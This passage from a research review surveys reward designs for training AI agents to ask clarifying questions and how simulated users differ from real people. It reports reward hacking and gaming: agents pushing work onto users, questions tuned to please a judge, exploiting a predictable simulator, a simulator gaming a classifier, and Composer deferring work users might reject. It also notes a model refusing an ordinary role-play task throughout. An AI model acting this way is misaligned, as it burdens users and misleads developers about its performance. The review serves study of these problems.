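*TIPS*, by Xie and colleagues, uses potential-based reward shaping to keep the total reward from growing with the number of questions. The potential is based on a teacher model's probability of the right answer. In the standard form of this technique, the agent earns the increase in the potential at each step and gives back the accumulated amount at the end. The extra rewards then add up to the same total for every conversation that starts from the same place, so the agent gains nothing by splitting a question into several.

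This kind of shaping makes learning easier without changing which policy is best, so it can't prevent needless questions. If the best policy under a success-only reward asks all three billing questions, it remains the best policy after shaping. The developer would still have to subtract some reward for the burden on the user.

### The effort of answering

An agent rewarded for information gain gets the same reward for a question that takes the user a second to answer as for one that takes an hour, if the replies are equally informative. It may even get the highest reward for asking the user to do the whole job, since the reply would then contain the right answer.

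CIGAsk avoids this by instructing its simulated user that it doesn't know the answer and must never give numbers, so the agent can't get the user to read the table or do the calculation. Without such a rule, training a coding agent this way would encourage effort shifting. The agent could earn a large reward for "Please run the tests and paste the log here", but it would earn no information reward for running the tests itself, because CIGAsk rewards only information from the user.

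Rewarding information from tools in the same way would remove this bias, but the agent would then get the same reward for asking the user as for finding the answer with a tool. The reward would still need a penalty for the user's effort, such as one based on Sun and colleagues' effort classes.

A large information gain can also help the user less than a small one. A reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 0.7% earns 0.58, close to the maximum, although the agent will still almost certainly fail. One that raises it from 50% to 90% earns only 0.18. Logarithms do help when several questions contribute to the answer. In the earlier four-jacket example, both questions earn the same reward, because each doubles the chance of guessing correctly.

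### Other measures of what a question reveals

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that search for information. It rewards each search by the increase in the agent's probability of giving the right answer, rather than the increase in the logarithm of that probability. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% earns 0.006, and one from 50% to 90% earns 0.4. Each turn also gets credit for later turns, with less weight on more distant ones, so a search that makes the next one useful is rewarded for that too.

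IGPO uses the current agent to calculate these probabilities, so the reward for a search can change during training. Li and colleagues' own method, CIGAsk, got worse when they changed only its scorer to the current agent, but this isn't a direct test of IGPO.

Both methods need a known right answer. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the reward on how much a reply affects the agent's next action. It compares the probability of that action given the real reply with its probability when the reply is replaced by "No information found", and gives a larger reward for a larger difference. This works for tasks with no single right answer, but it can also reward questions whose answers don't matter to the user. If the agent asks whether a warning message should be green or blue, the reply largely determines its next edit, even if the user doesn't care about the colour.

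Kong and colleagues therefore combine information gain with a reward for the outcome, and give information gain less weight when some attempts in a group do better than others. Without this adjustment, the average conversation grew from 10.4 to 13.5 turns. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information gain, generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?" made up 12.4% with the adjustment and 31.2% without it.

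A weakness of the adjustment is that it gives information gain the most weight when all attempts have the same outcome, including when every attempt succeeds. On tasks the agent has already mastered, it therefore learns only to prefer turns whose replies change its next action. Rewarding information alone doesn't work. When Kong and colleagues removed the outcome reward, the 7-billion-parameter agent's average score across their benchmarks fell from 0.455 to 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267.

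A developer can also use another language model to judge the question itself. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to score questions on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether they helped with the task. The agent also earned up to one point for writing its reasoning and its question in the right format, with only partial credit if it left out the question. It received no reward for completing the task.

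Even so, success on tasks such as booking restaurants rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Good questions evidently helped the agent finish sooner. But a model trained to prefer successful conversations with questions over failed ones without them did almost as well, at 45.7%, so it isn't clear how much the judge contributed.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for excessive questions and could encourage long or repetitive ones. They built their training conversations around requests that needed clarification, which hides the problem, but the format reward would still favour asking when a request is clear. The agent might also learn to write questions that merely appeal to the judge, as the judge-trained models did in Gandhi and colleagues' study.

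### Learning when to stop

All these rewards concern the value of a question, but an agent also needs to recognise when it knows enough. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains this decision separately, using simulated medical interviews. The researchers find a point where one more question and answer raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points. They then make a copy of the conversation, changing only that exchange, so that the chance stays below 30%. The model learns to stop after the original and continue after the altered version. It also learns from written explanations of each decision.

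The pairs prevent the model from relying on the length of the conversation to decide when to stop. A model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the interview went on, whatever the patient had said. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop just after the informative answer.

When Liu and colleagues added reinforcement learning, with +1 for each correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for each wrong one, the conversations tended to get longer. The penalty was the same for stopping too early as for continuing too long, and nothing in the reward increased with the number of questions. CaRT also doesn't choose the questions, which come from a separate model, so it could end a series of needless questions sooner but couldn't improve the questions themselves.

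### Judging a question by what follows

Another approach, used by CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), is to play out possible future turns with a simulated user after each reply and reward the reply for how those conversations turn out. For the billing request, it could compare asking about old invoices now with rewriting them without asking and having the user complain later. The reward for the question would then reflect the repair work it prevents, which a measure of immediate information might miss.

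The result still depends on how the developer scores the simulated conversations. If only success counts, the agent has a reason to ask needless questions. If the score also subtracts the user's effort, the simulations can show whether asking a question now saves the user more work than it creates. According to Acikgoz and colleagues, CollabLLM was designed for general conversation and doesn't require the agent to complete tasks or use tools, so it doesn't directly test whether an agent would ask the user for something its tools could find.

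Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose search queries for questions that require several pieces of evidence. At a given point in a search, they sampled eight possible queries, continued from each, and taught the model to prefer those that led to the required evidence sooner. They then used the model, without further training, in a customer-service agent with a simulated customer.

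In one task, a customer wanted to change the size of some boots in an order but couldn't remember the order number or email address. An agent using the untrained model asked for these details sixteen times and never changed the order. With the trained model, the agent used the customer's name and ZIP code to find the account, the order and the right boots. Across 25 retail tasks, the success rate rose from 12–13% to 32–34%, depending on the instructions, and the agent asked about 1.3 fewer questions per conversation. Training didn't detectably change the number of follow-up messages from the customer, but that number was 1.6 to 1.8 lower than with a prompted model 15 times larger.

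Learning to find information didn't teach the model to stop reliably. After learning to imitate good decisions on one set of search tasks, it stopped in 95% of cases where it already had all the evidence, but sometimes stopped too early. Levy and colleagues then trained it to prefer asking whenever evidence was missing. This made it continue more often when it needed to, but it stopped in only 43% of the cases where it had all the evidence.

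## Do these rewards still work when a person replaces the simulated user?

Developers tested most of these rewards on simulated users, who never get tired of answering. A burdensome question can lead a real person to give a worse reply or end the conversation, so even a reward based only on success would discourage some of these questions. If the simulated user doesn't react this way, the developer has to restore that incentive by adding a penalty to the reward or making the simulated user behave more like a person. Both are hard to get right. People who tried Sun and colleagues' trained agent still complained about repeated questions, even though its reward had penalised burdensome ones.

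### What a tireless user leaves out

Suppose each question about the billing request has probability d of making the user give up, which counts as a failure. If the agent succeeds with probability s when the user stays through all n questions, its overall chance of success is s(1 − d)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the three questions from the earlier example.

| Questions asked | Success if nobody leaves | Success if 1% leave at each question | Success if 3% leave at each question |
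|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.898 | 0.844 |

Under the same reward function, the agent does best by asking all three questions if the simulated user never leaves, two if 1% of users leave at each question, and only the one about old invoices if 3% leave at each question.

Tiredness can have a similar effect on users who stay. If the agent asks about old invoices last, and a tired user answers that question wrongly one time in ten, success falls from 0.925 to about 0.83, which is lower than the 0.90 the agent would have achieved by asking only that question.

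However, these effects appear only when a burden changes what the user does. An employee whose company has chosen the agent may answer every question carefully but resent the wasted time. A reward based only on task success would not penalize that burden, even if the agent were trained with real people.

### How simulated users differ from people

A language model that plays a user tends to be easier to work with than a person. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated users for conversational search, found that the default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. A classifier could tell the two apart with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Telling the model to be brief, or showing it real messages to copy, changed the averages, but the classifier still scored at least 0.85. According to Google Research's *ConvApparel*, simulators can also be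 unusually patient and know far more about a subject than a shopper would. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

Differences between simulated users and people make an agent's questions look less burdensome than they are. The simulator usually has a full description of what the user wants, so it can look up the answer to a question about, for example, a date format, which a person may never have thought about.

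Simulators also stay in conversations that people would leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. The main comparison gave a simulator the start of 374 of these conversations and compared its next message with what the customer had written. For customers who eventually paid, the simulator showed about the right level of interest. For those who didn't, it asked about the price while the real customers said "not now" and stopped. It expressed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% for the real customers, and seemed to be weighing up the purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%.

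Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This brought its average interest much closer to that of real customers, but mostly by making it show too little interest when it played people who did buy. The difference in error between buyers and non-buyers fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. An instruction can therefore make simulated users lose interest more often without better matching which real users do. The exact figures probably don't apply to coding agents, whose users want something done and would put up with more than someone hearing a sales pitch.

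Some comparisons have found a smaller gap. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025) replaced one simulated colleague with a person in each of a small set of tasks. The people wrote slightly longer replies and asked more clarifying questions, and the agent did slightly better. These people had been told to act as respectful business colleagues, which may have made them more cooperative than usual. People also gave Qian and colleagues' agent more useful hints than the simulator did. People can be better partners than a simulator when they are interested in the task, though bored people can be much worse.

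### What people leave out after a wrong answer

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) reports a comparison that deals directly with agents' questions. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and some incomplete or outdated records. An operator, played by a person or a simulator, knows the missing facts but reveals them only in reply to questions about a specific object, so a general question like "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

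Some of the missing facts matter and others only sound as if they do. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't, because the best plan would have it back in time anyway. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a twin of the first. They calculate the value of a fact h as

Δ = min_x max{ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h)}.

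Here x is a plan and ℓ is its loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that can't be carried out. Δ is the loss the agent risks even with the safest plan if it doesn't find out whether h is true. Δ is zero if the same plan is best either way.

A fact can change the result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The value of asking also depends on what the agent already knows. Asking about the 10:00 deadline has a value of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, and 0.007 for one that has learned everything else.

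Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. Tang and colleagues compared them with a default simulator, a language model that received the facts and the rules for answering. The biggest difference came after the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulator did this in 7% of its replies.

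If a simulated user nearly always explains what is wrong with a plan, guessing becomes a good strategy for the agent. Suppose the agent is missing one fact, can revise its plan twice, and has the same chance of hearing the fact after each rejection. It would learn the fact within two rejections 99.5% of the time with the default simulator and about 82% of the time with people. An agent trained with the simulator could learn to submit a bad plan and wait for the correction instead of asking first. This strategy leaves the checking to the user and works less well with real users.

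The people were more helpful than the default simulator in some ways. They disclosed slightly more facts per reply, 1.36 compared with 1.24, and the agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% with the simulator. After revisions, these figures fell to 7.6% with people and 6.1% with the simulator. The average loss of the final plan was 0.117 with people and 0.085 with the simulator, a difference well within the margin of error. The simulator clearly behaved differently from the people, but the study doesn't show that this changed how good the finished plans were.

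It may also understate the gap, because the participants had help that a dispatcher in the middle of a shift would not. They had the missing facts in front of them, could see each plan checked against the true conditions, and could use a helper that pointed to the relevant fact. A good dispatcher might, however, know the facts by heart.

Tang and colleagues then tested four models on all 43 tasks, using a simulated operator based on the human sessions. Between 58% and 98% of the first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the model received every fact at the start. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before their first plan. On the larger tasks that made up most of the remainder, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions without working out which answers could change its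 plan, and uncovered 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

The average loss of the three models' first plans ranged from 0.60 to 0.82, but after up to two rejections it was between 0.42 and 0.45 for all of them, so a score for the final plan hides most of the difference. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked 0.6 questions per task and still cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62, because it learned from each rejection that something was wrong. An agent rewarded only for its final plan therefore has little incentive to ask good questions. Scoring the first plan as well would create that incentive.

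Ask2Decide tests agents and doesn't train them, but the value it assigns to each fact could serve as a reward for questions. A question about vehicle 2 would then earn nothing, however much the agent learned from the answer. The method needs a task that software can solve exactly, so it wouldn't work for the billing request.

### An agent that learns its simulator

An agent can also learn habits that work only with the simulator it trained with. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with an agent for customer-service tasks such as changing an order. The reward was based on comparing the final database with the correct one.

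Zeng and colleagues trained two agents with DeepSeek V3.2 simulating the user, setting the simulator's temperature to 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, so the first agent received much more predictable replies. That agent earned more reward in training and did so sooner.

Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 playing the user. On the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at low temperature rose until about step 600 or 700 and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the user, the same agent's score stayed high throughout. The agent trained at high temperature held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. They show these results as curves and don't state the scores.

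A developer who relied only on the training reward, or only on tests with the training simulator, would have chosen the worse agent and kept training it long after its performance with other users began to drop. Yao and colleagues saw a similar drop when they changed the judge in Turtle-Gym. LOGIGEN's main result, a 79.5% success rate, may be somewhat inflated because DeepSeek V3.2 again played the user in those tests.

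Zeng and colleagues suggest that the low-temperature agent learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew extra hints from the simulator. This is plausible, since a predictable user makes such phrasing easy to find, but they give no examples. The agent may instead have got used to one way of talking and coped badly with another. Either way, a correct final database didn't show that the agent could work with a different user.

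Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, describe two faults that an agent could exploit. Simulators sometimes accept wrong results, and they sometimes reveal the answer too early. Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the expected reward with real users can differ from the expected reward in simulation:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δ_i, for i = 0 to H − 1.

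H is the number of turns, R_max is the most reward a turn can earn, and δ_i measures how differently the simulator and real users react at turn i. Early differences count more because they affect every later turn. If δ is the same at each turn, the limit is 6δR_max for three turns and 21δR_max for six, so it more than triples when the conversation doubles in length.

This is an upper limit, and the actual gap could be much smaller. If only the final result earns a reward, the same reasoning gives a limit proportional to the number of turns, not its square. Still, an agent that asks more questions has more turns in which the simulator can mislead it, so simulated results are least reliable for the agents that ask the most.

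### More varied and more human simulators

The simplest remedy is to vary the simulated user. Raising the temperature helped in the LOGIGEN experiment, and Zeng and colleagues suggest also using several models and personalities and adding interruptions. Temperature mainly changes the wording, so a simulator at temperature 1.0 may still answer a ninth question without complaint. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) found that even strong agents did markedly worse when simulated users stopped cooperating, so developers need to vary behaviour as well.

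Another remedy is to train the simulator on what real users write. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared simulators by training the same small assistant with each one, keeping the reward, judges and training method the same. Some simulators were language models instructed to play a user. Another was trained on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

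The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, even though the trained assistant had earned more reward in training. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on human messages 58.1% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of simulator can determine whether training helps real users.

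The researchers could compare more versions of the assistant on a benchmark built from real requests. The table shows how often each trained assistant did better than the untrained one.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model, starting from a real first message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with varied personalities | 61.3% |
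| Model trained on human messages | 68.4% |
| Larger model trained on human messages | 75.0% |

Varied personalities helped, but less than human data did. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain. The assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator based on human messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator did well with the role-playing ones. Testing an agent with simulators it wasn't trained with is therefore an easy way to find some of these problems before people encounter them.

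The gains were largest in creative writing, role play and editing. In mathematics and coding, the type of simulator made no significant difference, perhaps because success there depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user. Judges set the reward by scoring the quality of the assistant's replies, with no penalty for burdening the user, and conversations had at most five user messages. The experiment shows that human data can make a simulator more useful, but it didn't test whether a penalty on questions would suit real users if it were tuned with such a simulator.

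Tang and colleagues tried a method for Ask2Decide that needs less data. Their calibrated operator, CalOp, first picks a type of reaction at random, at rates taken from the human sessions. It then selects the facts to reveal and writes a reply of a typical length. After wrong plans, it left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies, close to the human rate of 43%. Across 11 measures, its average distance from human behavior was about half that of the default simulator. Its effect on agents' scores was mixed. On 24 tasks, CalOp led to more perfect final plans than the default simulator (20 compared with 17) but also to a slightly higher average loss.

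CalOp copies average rates, which may not be enough for training. It could reject plans tersely as often as people do but at the wrong moments, much as Chen's simulator lost interest in the wrong conversations. If the simulator's impatience doesn't depend on what the agent asked, the agent can't learn which questions make people impatient.

Simulators trained on human messages have a different weakness: they leave out requests they were supposed to make. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, count a simulated conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the task, ends properly, avoids basic errors and can pass as human. Only 14.1% of conversations from the best earlier simulator were valid. That was the simulator Suh and colleagues had trained, so even a flawed one can produce a better assistant. Prompted models covered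 the task well but rarely sounded human. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most natural of them, passed the naturalness test in 10.2% of conversations.

Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2%. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for covering the task and for fooling a classifier meant to tell simulated users from real ones. In early experiments with a fixed classifier, the simulator hacked the second reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and ending conversations sooner. The researchers fixed this by retraining the classifier every 25 steps.

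The remaining invalid conversations can skew what an agent learns about asking questions. If the simulated user never mentions that old invoices must stay unchanged, even when the agent asks, the agent fails whatever it does. Asking doesn't help in those conversations, so an agent penalized for questions would learn to ask less than it should.

### Simulated users who can leave

A simulator could also give users limited patience. *Interacting with Non-Cooperative User* (Lei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for an agent that leads a conversation about films from a starting topic to a goal topic. Each simulated user likes some topics more than others, and its satisfaction is its average liking for the topics so far. An ordinary user cooperates while satisfaction is above 0.5, changes the subject when it is between 0.4 and 0.5, and quits at 0.4 or below. A user with low tolerance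 quits at 0.5, and one with high tolerance quits at about 0.33.

The reward had these parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The conversation reaches the goal topic | +20 |
| The user quits | −10 |
| The conversation reaches the turn limit (20) without the goal topic | −10 |
| The user's satisfaction changes | 100 times the change |
| The conversation moves closer to or further from the goal topic | Depends on the distance, with less weight in later turns |

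The agent learned to give more weight to topics users liked, and less to reaching the goal, when users were less tolerant. Its completion score, which counts later successes slightly less, was 22.5% with low-tolerance users and 34.5% with high-tolerance users. Satisfaction was 61.9% for low-tolerance users and 57.3% for high-tolerance users.

But a simple rule that always chose the topic closest to the goal scored much higher on completion, with 57.0% across all users compared with the agent's 29.7%. Even with the least tolerant users, it scored 48.2%. Satisfaction was lower under this rule, but an agent rewarded only for completion would still have done better by pushing toward the goal, despite the risk that users would quit. The trained agent probably held back because its reward counted satisfaction directly, with a rise of 0.1 worth half as much as a success.

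Lei and colleagues tested the agent only on simulated users, who quit because they disliked the topics. For an assistant that asks questions, the simulated user's patience would have to depend on the number of questions and the effort each one takes. A fixed limit would work badly because, if every user left at the fourth question, the agent could ask three without penalty, as it can under a cap on turns. If users varied in patience and became gradually more likely to leave with each question, the agent would have a reason to leave out any question it didn't need.

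The penalties also need more thought than they did for film topics. An agent that admits on the third turn that it can't do the job wastes less of the user's time than one whose user gives up on the fifteenth. If both failures receive the same penalty, the reward doesn't encourage the agent to admit this early.

Random departures slow learning because the agent is sometimes penalised for a good question when the user happens to leave. The developer can create the same incentive by subtracting the expected loss from the reward. In the billing example, a 3% chance of leaving after the first question lowers success from 0.900 to 0.873, so a penalty of 0.027 for that question would have the same average effect without the noise. This is one way to base the penalty on people's behaviour instead of guessing it, but the developer would need records of how often users leave after different kinds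 of question. The developer would also have to add a penalty for the burden on users who stay.

Developers need to know why conversations end, whether the simulator leaves or the reward subtracts a penalty. Simulators trained on human messages sometimes stop before they have mentioned all their requirements, which looks like a loss of patience. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a persuasion game in which Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user on all 672 turns, and the software replaced each refusal with a stock reply and a reward of zero. Every agent scored 0.00 with this user, whatever it said. In training, such a simulator would teach the agent nothing. If it refused only in some conversations, the agent might learn to avoid questions that had nothing to do with the refusal.

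### Training on real users

Training on real users, as Cursor does with Composer, removes the error that comes from simulating them. The agent learns from what people actually do, including when they get tired, misread questions or leave for their own reasons.

Training with real users also rewards the agent for their reactions. The agent can then earn more reward by steering users toward easier tasks or, as Composer did, by putting off work they might reject. A simulator with a fixed goal prevents the steering.

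Ratings from real users can also hide the burden of answering questions, because people who leave often don't rate the conversation. Suppose one agent asks a single question, and 95 of 100 users finish and give it an average of 4 stars out of 5. Another agent asks six questions, 30 of 100 users leave, and the 70 patient ones who remain give it an average of 4.2. Training on these ratings would favour the second agent. If each abandoned session counted as one star, the averages would be 3.85 and 3.24, which would favour the first. But some users leave because they already have what they need, and counting them as failures would encourage the agent to keep them talking.

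The agent also has to experiment on people. To detect the tiny benefit of the third billing question, it would have to ask that question of about 45,000 users who probably didn't need to answer it. Group-relative training, which compares several attempts at the same request, is difficult too, because a live user normally sees only one.

A developer can learn from people's behaviour without using their approval as the reward. Suh and colleagues used human messages to build a better simulator, then had judges who knew the user's goal score the assistant. A developer could similarly use real sessions to estimate how often people quit, how long they take to answer and how often they fail to correct the agent, and build those estimates into a simulator with fixed goals. Real users' behaviour would then determine the penalty for asking a question, and the original request would determine whether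 the task succeeded. The developer would need to update the estimates regularly, because an agent that asks different questions will get reactions that the old records don't contain.
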